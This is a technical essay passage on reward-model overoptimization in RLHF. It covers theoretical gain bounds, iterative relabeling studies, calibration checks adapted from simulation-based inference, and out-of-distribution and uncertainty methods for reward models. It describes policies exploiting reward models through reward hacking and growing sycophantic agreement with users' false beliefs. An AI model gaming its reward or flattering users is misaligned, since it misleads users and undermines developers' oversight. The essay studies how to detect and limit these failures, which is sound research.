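The proof bounds the gain once by the KL budget and once by the data. For the budget, it uses a standard inequality. If P and Q are two distributions and f is any function, the average of f under P is at most KL(P‖Q) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Take P as the optimized policy, Q as the starting policy and f as t times the chosen response's reward above μ, for some positive t. Under the starting policy the reward is normal, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

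Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and the right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The bound from the data depends on how many different responses were compared, which is at most 2M for M comparisons. The labels give no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays at μ. All of the gain must come from compared responses that suit the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of those. Even if all their rewards were known, a policy could do no better than pick the best one. By the same kind of minimization over t, the expected maximum of that many normal variables exceeds μ by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both bounds hold for any way of fitting a reward model, even with a perfect network.

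If pM is 10,000, the data bound is about 4.45σ. Raising pM to 100,000 takes ten times as many comparisons but increases the bound by only 11%, to about 4.94σ. The useful KL budget rises from about 9.9 to 12.2 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained proxies on datasets with M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached on new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each. With noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and best-of-n selection, it explained 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The difference between √(log M) and log M was not statistically significant for that proxy, but it was for the two larger ones. When the team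 drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of them, the fits fell to about 95% or 96%.

The experiment therefore supports very slow growth more firmly than it supports the exact formula. Each fit uses ten datasets. The test responses were also new and appeared in none of the comparisons, so the proxies could score them only by generalizing from other prompts. The theory represents this generalization with a single number, p, which nobody has measured.

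The theory also predicts a ceiling rather than a decline. To show that a policy can come close to the bound, the paper uses a proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Averaged over possible rewards and labels, the proxy reward equals the gold reward for every policy, so raising one raises the other. This proxy gives a score of μ to any response unlike those in the comparisons, however long or strange it is. A trained network instead extrapolates, like the straight line that predicted 17 for a 500-word answer. The decline comes from the difference between the network's scores and this proxy's scores, which is the amortization error on inputs the training data do not cover.

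### When an estimate chooses its own data

One branch of simulation-based inference lets the network's output influence its later inputs. An amortized network for the thrown ball trains on angles from the whole prior. Most of those throws land far from 13 meters, so they are wasted if only the 13-meter throw matters. Sequential methods therefore work in rounds. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The first round draws angles from the prior. Each later round draws them from the current posterior estimate for the observed distance, adds the new throws to the training set and retrains the network.

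The new angles no longer follow the prior, which biases the result. *Active Sequential Posterior Estimation for Sample-Efficient Simulation-Based Inference* (2024) states that if training angles come from p̃(θ) instead of the prior p(θ), the network learns a distribution proportional to p(θ|x) × p̃(θ)/p(θ). Suppose the prior gives the low and high angles equal probability, and the true posterior gives the low one 60%. If each round trained only on its own throws without a correction, the estimate for the low angle would rise from 60% to 69% to 77% over three rounds, as if the same throw had been observed three times. Existing methods remove this bias by reweighting the throws or transforming the network's output.

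But a correction cannot supply throws that nobody simulated. Suppose the first round mistakenly gives the high angle a probability of 0.1%. Only about one of the next 1,000 throws will use that angle, so the network will have almost no data that could reveal the mistake. Hermans and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that overconfidence can grow from round to round in this way. On seven benchmarks, they found that every type of method they tested could be overconfident, and that sequential methods tended to be worse than amortized ones.

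Sequential methods are also hard to check because each run gives a posterior for only one observation. To measure coverage, Hermans and colleagues had to repeat each procedure for 300 observations. This took about 2,800 processor-days per method on the common benchmarks, compared with about 200 for an amortized method. *Deep inference of simulated strong lenses in ground-based surveys* (2025) avoided sequential estimation partly because of overconfidence and partly because every new observation would need its own rounds.

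Reinforcement learning on a reward model has a similar loop if people judge the policy's new responses and developers retrain the reward model on those judgments. The policy produces more of the responses that the reward model scores highly, so those are the ones people see. If a response's score is too high, people will soon judge it and retraining will correct the score. But if the score of a good response is too low, the policy stops producing it, nobody judges it, and the error stays, like the missing peak at the high angle. Relabeling should therefore be much better at correcting scores that are too high than scores that are too low.

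### Relabeling the policy's new responses

The main reply to the optimization view is that developers can update the reward model instead of leaving it fixed. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual cycle, in which developers train the reward model on the current comparisons, optimize the policy against it, and sample new pairs from that policy to compare. Developers have used this cycle for Claude and Llama models. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes the field as moving further, from training reward models separately toward updating the reward model and the policy together.

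Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting the distance d into k equal rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k, if α and β stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The α term does not change, so relabeling would reduce only the part of the shortfall that grows with distance from the training data, not the part from ordinary noise.

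*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested relabeling over four rounds, each of which collected preferences on 1,000 instructions. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the proxies 70 and 160 million. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero beyond about 200 nats of divergence. By the fourth, every way of reusing the comparisons kept gold scores positive at high divergence, as long as each round restarted the policy from its original version. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the reward model more data. Using only the latest comparisons kept the amount of data constant and still prevented the collapse, so fresh responses helped even without additional data.

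The gains flattened after about three rounds, and every version still showed some overoptimization after four. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its responses had become less varied, so the next round had a narrower range to work with. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that distance adds up from round to round, so it describes continuing without a restart, which did worst here.

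Some of the benefit is available without new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to write. This resembles the reweighting in sequential inference. It improved the final policies on summarization and chatbot tasks, which supports the idea that a shift in responses causes much of the damage. Like any reweighting, it can't help with responses missing from the old data.

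Choosing comparisons as training proceeds can also make each one more informative. Aouad and colleagues approach their bound by comparing every pair within a fixed group, so 10,000 comparisons cover only 141 responses. If labels had no noise, a knockout tournament could find the best of 10,001 responses with 10,000 comparisons. The best of 10,001 is about 3.9σ above average, compared with about 2.6σ for the best of 141.

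*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system of this kind at Google DeepMind, using fewer than 20,000 labels, matched a policy trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. The system updates the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, it samples 16 responses and requests a label for the pair on which a group of small networks disagrees most. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels, so the reduction could differ with human labelers. Extra labels help so little in ordinary training that it takes a great many of them to match even a modest improvement in the policy.

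Constant updating alone did not make training stable. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. They prevented this by adding a small positive number to each reinforcement signal. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate also prevented the collapse, but gave worse policies.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that relabeling can even reinforce the errors it is meant to correct. The policy's responses affect its reward in two ways. They earn a score now, and they change the reward model when it next trains on them. Standard methods optimize only the current score. A policy that took both effects into account would avoid responses that the reward model overrates, because the next round of training would lower their scores. In a simplified case, the missing term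 is

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²,

where r is the reward model's score, U is the true value, and ‖∇r‖² measures how easily training on the response changes its score. The term is negative when the model overrates a response.

In a simulated task with a known best answer, a policy trained the standard way moved toward that answer and then drifted away. Adding the missing term prevented the drift. Gauthier and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model for 500 rounds, using another model as the judge. On 817 factual questions, the version with the term won 440 comparisons against standard training and lost 256, but it needs the judge's preferences whenever it selects a response. A version that instead estimates the term from changes in the reward model won 242, lost 201 and tied 374.

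These experiments made collapse fairly easy. The reward model in the simulation was small and trained on only the 50 most recent examples, and in the language model test only its last layer could change. A model with too little capacity may be able to correct its scores for one kind of response only by making them worse for another, and it can't retain what it learned from old examples once they are dropped from training. Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was most likely when the reward model could not represent the true values, and that a larger one helped considerably. Wolf and colleagues likewise got their best results by keeping every old comparison. Relabeling seems to work when the reward model has enough capacity and memory to use the new labels, as we would expect if the network explanation is right.

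All of these relabeling tests with known results used a model as the judge and treated its preferences as the truth. Relabeling can restore coverage, but it cannot correct a bias that the labelers have in every round. In the muscle example, one round of training with b = 1 raised agreement with the user's false belief from 30% to 39%. If the same labelers judge the new responses, the retrained reward model will favor agreement as much as before. If each round starts from the latest policy, agreement rises to 49%, 59% and 68% in rounds two to four, even if the reward model fits every new label perfectly.

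## Does good average calibration protect rare inputs?

Optimization can make a rare kind of response common, so developers need to know beforehand whether a reward model scores rare inputs correctly. They usually rely on average calibration over a large set of comparisons. Researchers in simulation-based inference use stricter calibration checks, but the most common ones also average over all inputs, so a network can pass them and still be badly wrong about a rare input.

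### Checks that average over all inputs

Testing a network on one known case reveals little. Suppose someone throws a ball at 30 degrees and the network's 95% interval for the angle doesn't include 30. The network could still be right, because, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out, correct 95% intervals miss the truth 5% of the time. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, therefore repeat the test over many known cases. For the thrown ball, simulation-based calibration (SBC) has four steps:

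1. Draw an angle from the prior.
2. Simulate a throw at that angle and record the distance.
3. Give the distance to the network and draw 99 angles from the posterior it returns.
4. Count how many of the 99 are smaller than the true angle. This count is the true angle's rank, from 0 to 99.

If the posterior is correct, the true angle and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution given the distance, so every rank is equally likely and the histogram of ranks over many throws should be flat. A ∪ shape means the true angle falls at the edges too often, so the posteriors are too narrow on average. A ∩ shape means they are too wide, and too many high ranks mean the network's angles are too small. According to Deistler and colleagues, reliable results typically take 1,000 to 10,000 simulations. An amortized network can handle that many in seconds or minutes.

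With several unknowns, SBC usually makes a separate histogram for each, so it can miss errors in how they vary together. Expected coverage checks the unknowns jointly by measuring the share of the network's regions that contain the true values. Each region is the smallest with the stated probability, which for 13 meters would be two separate ranges of angles. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (2022) shows that expected coverage is a special case of SBC that ranks the angles by the probability density the network gives them instead of by size.

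*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a third check, Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP). It starts from a random reference angle, say 45 degrees. If the true angle is 60 degrees, TARP calculates the share of the network's draws that are closer to 45 than 60 is, which are those between 30 and 60. Over many throws, this share should be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Lemos and colleagues built an estimator whose errors had the right sizes but depended on the true value in a predictable way. TARP detected the problem, but expected coverage did not, because it uses only the probability the network assigns to the truth. TARP also works on large problems. With 500 simulations, it distinguished an exact method from a slightly biased one on a task with 256 unknowns, the pixels of a distant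 galaxy.

### Overconfidence in practice

Hermans and colleagues measured expected coverage for seven algorithms on seven benchmarks, including an epidemic on a grid, a queue of customers, predators and prey, and colliding black holes. Training budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each amortized algorithm and budget, they trained five networks and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulations, at confidence levels from 5% to 95%. Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one benchmark, meaning that its regions contained the true values less often than the stated confidence level. Small training budgets made the problem worse, but large ones did not rule it out.

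Averaging the posteriors of five networks trained on the same data consistently gave higher coverage than the average single network. The networks disagree somewhat, so their average spreads over more values. The averaged posteriors were still sometimes overconfident. When the five networks trained on different random resamples of the data, coverage did not always improve, possibly because each network then saw fewer distinct examples.

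Hermans and colleagues also describe a simple correction. If a network's 95% regions contain the truth only 90% of the time, but its 98% regions contain it 95% of the time, researchers can use the 98% regions whenever they want 95% coverage. This corrects the average coverage, but it also widens regions that were already wide enough and may leave the worst ones too narrow.

Later work has tried to prevent overconfidence during training. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes two methods. Balancing adds a penalty that favors calibrated or underconfident answers. The other method uses Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over their weights and can work with few simulations. The checks have also become easier to run. The *GenSBI* toolkit (2026) provides SBC histograms, TARP and coverage plots, and a local check, and reports good TARP results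 on five benchmark tasks.

Passing these checks doesn't guarantee good posteriors. In *Coverage is not enough*, Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026) trained networks on 800 simulations to estimate a number that describes the statistics of density variations in the early universe. The networks passed SBC and TARP. The team then compared them with a conventional likelihood on 1,000 simulated universes where the true value was zero. For the simplest summary of the data, the two methods' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97, but the rank correlation between their posterior widths was only 0.48. The conventional widths were similar across universes, while the network's varied much more.

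When the network used two summaries together, its posteriors were often too wide, and the combination could constrain the answer less than either summary alone. More data should not make a correct posterior wider on average, so this suggests a fault in the network. The comparison with the conventional method is weaker evidence, because that method assumes normally distributed data and the combined summaries failed five of six tests of normality.

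A calibration mismatch at a single true value isn't always an error. *Bayesian Workflow* notes that even exact Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not for each true value. Exact inference is calibrated for each observed input, though, so a local check should group cases by the network's input.

### Passing without using the input

A network that ignored the distance and always returned the prior would pass SBC. The true angle and the 99 draws would all come from the prior, so every rank would be equally likely. It would pass expected coverage for the same reason.

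The remedy is to let the check depend on the data. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows that SBC can then in principle detect any error in the posterior. For example, it could rank angles by how probable they make the observed distance. Most angles drawn from the prior make 13 meters improbable, but the true angle usually doesn't, so the true angle would rank near the top too often. This ranking needs a formula for the likelihood, which many simulators lack, but other functions of the angle and distance can also work. Lemos and colleagues likewise found that an estimator that always returned the prior passed TARP when they chose reference points without looking at the data, but failed when they placed the points near the first observation.

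Developers usually summarize a reward model's calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins, such as 70–80%, and find the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed rate in each bin. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. If a test set contains every pair twice, once in each order, the first response wins exactly half the time, so a reward model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero.

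A reward model can also pass a calibration check while using only part of its input. *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2021) proves that a model passes a standard check of this kind if its predictions are correct given some features of the input, even if it ignores the rest. The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no labels. Suppose people prefer the longer response 80% of the time on two-thirds of prompts and 20% of the time on the other third. They prefer it 60% of the time overall, so a reward model that looks only at length and always gives the longer response a 60% chance of being preferred has an ECE of zero. Yet its predictions are off by 20 percentage points on two-thirds of prompts and by 40 on the other third.

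Hermans and colleagues recommend measuring information gain, which is how much a network improves on the prior, alongside coverage. For a reward model, this is the loss from always answering 50% (ln 2, or 0.693) minus the model's average loss. The length-only model gains 0.020 nats per comparison, while a perfect model would gain 0.193. But a developer who measured 0.020 would not know that 0.193 was possible, because a small gain could also mean that people are nearly evenly split on most pairs. Measuring information gain can therefore detect a model that uses none of its input, but not necessarily one that leaves out an important feature.

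### Using several raters

An ordinary reward model returns a single probability for each pair, and the usual test item has one yes-or-no label, so SBC has little to rank. If the prediction is 80%, about four in five random draws from it favor one response, and the label ties with either those draws or the others. Modrák and colleagues recommend breaking ties at random, which makes the ranks for these pairs uniform whenever people pick the favored response 80% of the time on average. The check then reduces to ordinary calibration. Expected coverage doesn't help either, because for these pairs the smallest region with at least 90% probability contains both possible labels and so always contains the right one.

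Several labels per pair make the check more useful. If a prediction of 80% is right and ten randomly chosen people judge the pair, the chance that five or fewer pick the favored response is 3.3%. If people are evenly split, the chance is 62%. A count this low for one pair proves little, since it would occur in about 33 of every 1,000 pairs for which a prediction of 80% is correct. If it occurs in clearly more than 33 of every 1,000 pairs predicted at 80%, the model is wrong about some of those pairs.

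Suppose a reward model predicts that raters will prefer the first response 80% of the time for every pair in a group, but the true rate is 65% for half the pairs and 95% for the other half. With one label per pair, the model looks perfectly calibrated no matter how many pairs developers test, but they can see the error if ten raters label each pair.

| Raters who pick the favored response | Expected if every rate is 80% | Actual |
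|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 3.3% | 12.4% |
| 6 to 9 | 86.0% | 57.0% |
| All 10 | 10.7% | 30.6% |

Very low and very high counts are both too common, like the ∪ shape in SBC. Expected coverage now detects the error too, since counts of six to ten should cover 96.7% of the pairs but cover only 87.6%. Even two raters per pair would be enough to detect it with several hundred pairs, because they would disagree on 27.5% of pairs instead of the expected 32%.

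Counting how many raters pick the favored response can also test a reward model that returns a distribution, such as the Beta distributions used by Hong and colleagues. If the distribution has a mean of 80% and a concentration of 10, five or fewer of ten raters should pick that response 9.1% of the time. If this happens more often, the stated uncertainty is too small or the mean is too high.

Using several raters is therefore a good way to find out whether a reward model treats dissimilar pairs alike. But this method takes the raters' choices as the truth. It also still averages over pairs, so it won't find an error confined to a rare kind of input. TARP is less useful because it measures distances between possible answers, which reveals little when the output is a single probability. Its idea that a check should depend on the input is still useful for reward models.

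### How an average hides a rare failure

Suppose a kind of input makes up 0.1% of comparisons. The reward model predicts that people will prefer one response 90% of the time, but they are evenly split. This error adds at most 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 to the ECE, and less if other predictions in the same bin are wrong in the opposite direction.

Random variation in the labels adds much more to measured ECE than the rare kind of input does. With 10,000 comparisons in ten equal bins, even a perfect reward model would have a measured ECE of about 0.01, which is 25 times the rare kind's contribution of 0.0004. If a tenth of all predictions are near 90%, the rare kind makes up 1% of that bin and lowers its observed rate from 90% to 89.6%. That difference would reach two standard errors only with about 225,000 comparisons in total.

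A developer who suspected that the model was wrong about this kind of input could check with 20 labels. If people were evenly split, 14 or fewer labels would favor the predicted response 98% of the time. If the 90% prediction were right, that would happen only 1.1% of the time.

If training then raises the share of this kind of input to 30%, the same error can add as much as 0.12 to the ECE. Under the formula for reinforcement learning with b = 1, the share reaches 30% if the reward for this kind of response is about 6 higher than for the others. The original ECE was accurate for the original comparisons, but it no longer describes the responses the policy writes.

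SBC has the same limitation. With 10,000 throws and 100 possible ranks, each rank should occur about 100 times, give or take ten. If ten of the throws are of a rare kind and all get rank 0, the count for rank 0 rises from about 100 to 110. That is well within normal variation, even though those ten ranks would be alarming by themselves. Expected coverage and TARP also pool all the throws, so they wouldn't reveal the error either.

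### What WildReward's calibration shows

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on about 186,000 responses from real conversations with chatbots. A language model labeled each response based on the user's next message, on a scale from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. On the normal-difficulty set of RM-Bench, WildReward had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model.

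WildReward's scores estimate user satisfaction, so they don't directly give the probability that one response is better than another. Peng and colleagues therefore took the margin between the two scores and calculated

confidence = σ(a × margin + b).

They fitted a and b on half of the test set and measured the ECE on the other half. After this adjustment, confidence closely matched average accuracy on other pairs from the same benchmark, but this doesn't show that the adjustment would work on other prompts or on a policy's responses after training. The comparison with ArmoRM is informative only if both models' scores went through the same adjustment.

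This procedure can also give a low ECE when the margin carries no information. With a = 0 and b = 1.29, every pair would get a confidence of 78.4%. The larger WildReward model is 78.4% accurate on the full set, so the ECE would be close to zero. Another test gives better evidence that the margin is useful. When Peng and colleagues kept only the half of the pairs with the largest margins, accuracy rose to 87%, which implies roughly 70% on the other half.

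The ECE also pools different kinds of prompts. The smaller WildReward model was 65.8% accurate on code and 79.3% on chat. If the same margin means higher accuracy on chat than on code, a single choice of a and b will make the model overconfident on code and underconfident on chat, and these errors can cancel in the ECE.

Another experiment by Peng and colleagues shows how strongly accuracy on one kind of input can depend on a few labels. Users sometimes complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a sensitive request, so a good response can be labeled as bad. The team corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy with and without the correction.

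| RM-Bench prompts | With correction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Math | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Code | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| Safety, refusal is right | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Safety, helping is right | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Without the correction, accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal fell by 62 points, while accuracy on chat, math and code changed by at most one point. Even the average over the two safety sets would have fallen by only 18 points, because the model got better at recognizing when it should help. These figures measure accuracy rather than calibration, but averaging hides failures of both in the same way.

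### Local checks in simulation-based inference

A local check tests whether the network's posterior is right for a particular input. Ideally, researchers would compare the network's posterior for 13 meters with draws from the true posterior, but they use the network because they can't draw from the true one.

Zhao and colleagues instead learn from similar inputs. Their local coverage test simulates many throws and records whether each true angle is below the network's 10th percentile for that throw. It then trains a second model to predict the probability of this from the distance. The predicted probability should be 10% at every distance. If it is 25% near 13 meters, the network's angles there are too high or too tightly clustered, and repeating the test with other percentiles shows which. To find out how much the predictions would vary by chance, they retrain the second model on random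 results generated as if the network were correct. Testing many distances produces false alarms, so they recommend a standard correction that limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

In *L-C2ST*, Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023) train a classifier to tell whether the angle paired with a distance is the true one or was drawn from the network's posterior. If the classifier can do better than chance at 13 meters, the posterior there is wrong. On standard benchmarks, the method performed comparably to a test that needs samples from the true posterior, and outperformed local tests based on coverage.

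In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) adapt SBC to data already observed. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the steps. After a throw of 13 meters, researchers draw an angle from the posterior for that distance and simulate a second throw at that angle. They then infer the angle from both distances together and rank the drawn angle among draws from the new posterior. The simulated cases all resemble the real one, so results at other distances don't hide an error near 13 meters.

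However, like the sequential methods, this check draws its angles from the network's own posterior, so it can fail to detect a peak that this posterior leaves out. Ordinary SBC would be more likely to detect the missing peak, because it draws angles from the whole prior.

Local checks usually take more simulations than global ones. Deistler and colleagues warn that local checks can also be wrong, especially if they depend on a second network.

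### Local checks for reward models

The most direct local check for a reward model is to test it by slice. Developers would list the kinds of input they are worried about, collect fresh labels for each, and compare predicted and observed preference rates. Fifty slices with 20 labels each would take 1,000 labels. If the model predicts 90% for every pair, a slice on which people are evenly split would very probably stand out. About one in 90 slices where the prediction is correct would also look wrong by chance, so developers should collect more labels for any slice that fails. Smaller errors take more labels to detect, with about 100 per slice needed to distinguish a rate of 80% from a prediction of 90%.

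Slices must depend only on the prompt and responses, not on the labels. Suppose developers keep only the pairs on which all ten raters agree, because those labels seem most reliable. If the true rate at which raters pick the favored response is 80%, all ten pick it 10.7% of the time. The observed rate among those pairs is 100%, so a correct prediction of 80% seems much too low.

Testing by slice is the most dependable way to check kinds of input that developers can name, but it can't find kinds that nobody thought of. To find those, developers could adapt the local coverage test by training a second network to predict the reward model's errors. For each labeled comparison in a set the reward model hasn't seen, they would record 1 if the labeler picked the first response and 0 otherwise, then subtract the reward model's predicted probability. The second network would learn to predict this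 difference from the prompt and responses. If the reward model is right, the best prediction is zero everywhere. On the kind of input with a predicted rate of 90% and a true rate of 50%, it is −0.4. One label per pair would be enough, because the second network pools information from similar pairs.

A classifier like Linhart and colleagues' could use the same data to tell human choices from choices sampled with the reward model's probabilities. On that kind of input, the best possible classifier would be right 70% of the time instead of 50%. Sampling these choices requires no extra human labels.

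But an error predictor is also an amortized network and has the same trouble with rare inputs. If a kind of input makes up 0.1% of 10,000 comparisons, the predictor has only ten noisy examples to learn from. If it starts from the same language model as the reward model, it may miss the same features. Developers can use it to find unexpected errors on fairly common inputs, but a prediction near zero isn't evidence that the reward model is right about a rare one. When the predictor finds an error, developers can add its prediction to the reward model's, which is much like training the reward model on more data.

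Human labels are the main expense in all these checks. With ten raters per pair, a check with 10,000 pairs, at the upper end of what SBC typically uses, would take 100,000 labels. That is more than Stiennon and colleagues used to train their reward model.

Developers could save labels by testing the responses that matter most, taking test pairs from a partly trained policy instead of the original data. This follows the idea behind posterior SBC. If training has raised one kind of input from 0.1% to 30% of pairs, 1,000 pairs from the policy will contain about 300 examples of it, compared with about one in 1,000 original pairs. This is probably the best way to use limited labels to find responses that the reward model overrates. Like relabeling, it will mostly miss good responses that the reward model underrates, so some test pairs should still come from the starting model.

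## Can a reward model recognize inputs it cannot judge?

Testing by slice only works for kinds of input that someone has thought of, and every slice needs new labels. If a reward model could recognize the responses it scores unreliably, developers could have people judge those responses or give their scores less weight in training. Researchers have tried measuring how much an input differs from the training data and estimating how uncertain the model is about its score. Neither method requires labels for the new input, so neither measures the error directly.

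### Distance from the training data

In simulation-based inference, a summary network often compresses the data into a few numbers, called an embedding, and a second network turns the embedding into a posterior. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* adds a term to the training loss that pushes the embeddings of simulated data toward a standard bell curve in every dimension. If the embeddings of real data follow a different distribution, the simulator is probably missing something. The check uses embeddings because a posterior can look ordinary even when the data are unfamiliar.

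To compare the two sets of embeddings, the paper uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let κ be a similarity that is large for two nearby embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. Then

MMD² = average κ within the real data + average κ within the simulations − 2 × average κ between them.

The MMD is zero when the two distributions are identical. To set a threshold, researchers draw many simulated samples of the same size as the real one and record how large the MMD gets by chance. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the test wrongly flags 5% of samples that come from the simulator. The test has little power with very few real datasets, but five were enough to detect a mismatch almost every time in a model of COVID-19 outbreaks.

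A simpler measure for a single input is the Mahalanobis distance, which Kühmichel and colleagues suggest for embeddings that follow a bell curve. For an embedding z, it is

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training embeddings. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that is 2 above the mean on the first feature has a distance of 1, and 61% of training inputs are at least that far out. An input that is 2 above the mean on the second has a distance of 4, which only about one training input in 3,000 would reach.

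The result depends on what information the embedding keeps. In one test from the misspecification paper, a network had to infer the center of a cloud of 100 points. The MMD revealed that the points were more spread out than in the simulations when the embedding had four numbers, but not when it had two, which is all this task requires. However, the extra spread hardly hurt the two-number network's estimates of the center, while the four-number network's estimates got worse.

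That is reassuring for the point cloud, because its center does not depend on the spread, but a reward model lacks this protection. If its embedding leaves out whether a date is correct, an answer with the wrong date gets the same embedding and score as one with the right date, even though people would judge them differently.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a response is from those of the supervised fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts. The distance is computed in the embedding space of InfoRM, a reward model whose compressed embedding is meant to keep the information relevant to preferences. Responses that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers, while normal responses after reinforcement learning stayed close to the starting model's. This is direct evidence that distance can detect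 overrated responses, but a response could also be far from the starting model's because it is better than anything that model wrote.

A single mean and covariance can also miss unfamiliar inputs. If half the training responses are computer code and half are casual chat, the mean lies between the two groups. A response that resembles neither could have a distance from the mean near zero.

### Uncertainty about the score

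An ensemble is a group of reward models that differ in their starting weights or training data. Where the data determine the score, the members should agree. Elsewhere they may extrapolate differently, so their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares two kinds of ensemble with two other methods:

- several small networks that read the same frozen language model's embedding;
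- several sets of small trainable weights, called LoRA adapters, that modify the language model at every layer;
- one language model trained directly on comparisons, which scores each response several times while random parts of its last embedding are switched off (dropout);
- a Bayesian linear head, which is a single layer on a frozen embedding with a probability distribution over its weights.

Each method returns a score r and an uncertainty u, which give an interval r ± βu for a chosen β. The highest plausible probability that people prefer A to B comes from comparing the top of A's interval with the bottom of B's, and the lowest comes from comparing the opposite ends.

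For the Bayesian head, the uncertainty of a response with embedding z is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ (z_w − z_l)(z_w − z_l)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the training pairs, z_w and z_l are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ sets how strongly the prior holds the weights near zero. Suppose λ is 1 and the squared differences along one feature add up to 99. H is then 100 along that feature, so a response with a value of 1 for that feature has an uncertainty of 0.1. If no training pair differed along the feature, the uncertainty would be 1.

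This calculation is almost a Mahalanobis distance, so the two approaches overlap. *RewardUQ* omits weights that would make H depend on the model's predictions, since recomputing them takes too long when labels keep arriving. The labels have no effect on H in this version, because swapping the preferred and rejected responses leaves every term unchanged. The uncertainty would therefore be just as low if labelers had made the same mistake on every pair.

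Ensembles have a different problem, because comparisons do not fix the zero point of the scores. Suppose three members score responses A and B at 1 and 0, at 6 and 5, and at −4 and −5. Each member scores A one point above B, so all three predict that 73% of people prefer A. But the standard deviation of their scores is 5 for each response. With β = 1, the resulting bounds on the preference probability are almost 0 and 1, even though the three predictions are identical.

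These arbitrary offsets also hide real disagreement. If the members disagreed about one response with a standard deviation of 2, independently of the offsets, the measured standard deviation would rise only from 5 to about 5.4. *RewardUQ* fixes this by adding a penalty proportional to (r_w + r_l)² during training, which centers each pair's scores on zero. In the example, every member would then score A near 0.5 and B near −0.5. According to the paper, researchers often overlook this step.

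### What RewardUQ found

The study tested the methods on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and on Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which had already been trained on 26 million comparisons. The team ran the LoRA and dropout methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because these methods take more computation. They trained on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and evaluated on RewardBench.

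*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of those that are confident. The ranking score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

A model that gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 60 of them confidently, and is confidently wrong on 5 would score 0.58. If it were confident about all 100, its score would fall to 0.40.

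The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings but lost to the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The choice and size of the starting model mattered most. Methods with a frozen embedding did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. With an ordinary Qwen3 model, they did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods, which can adapt the language model itself. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

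The starting model matters, perhaps because a good embedding separates familiar responses from unfamiliar ones. A small network on top of a frozen embedding cannot express uncertainty about a feature the embedding lacks. Most earlier work started from generic language models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that it could have done better with models already trained to predict preferences.

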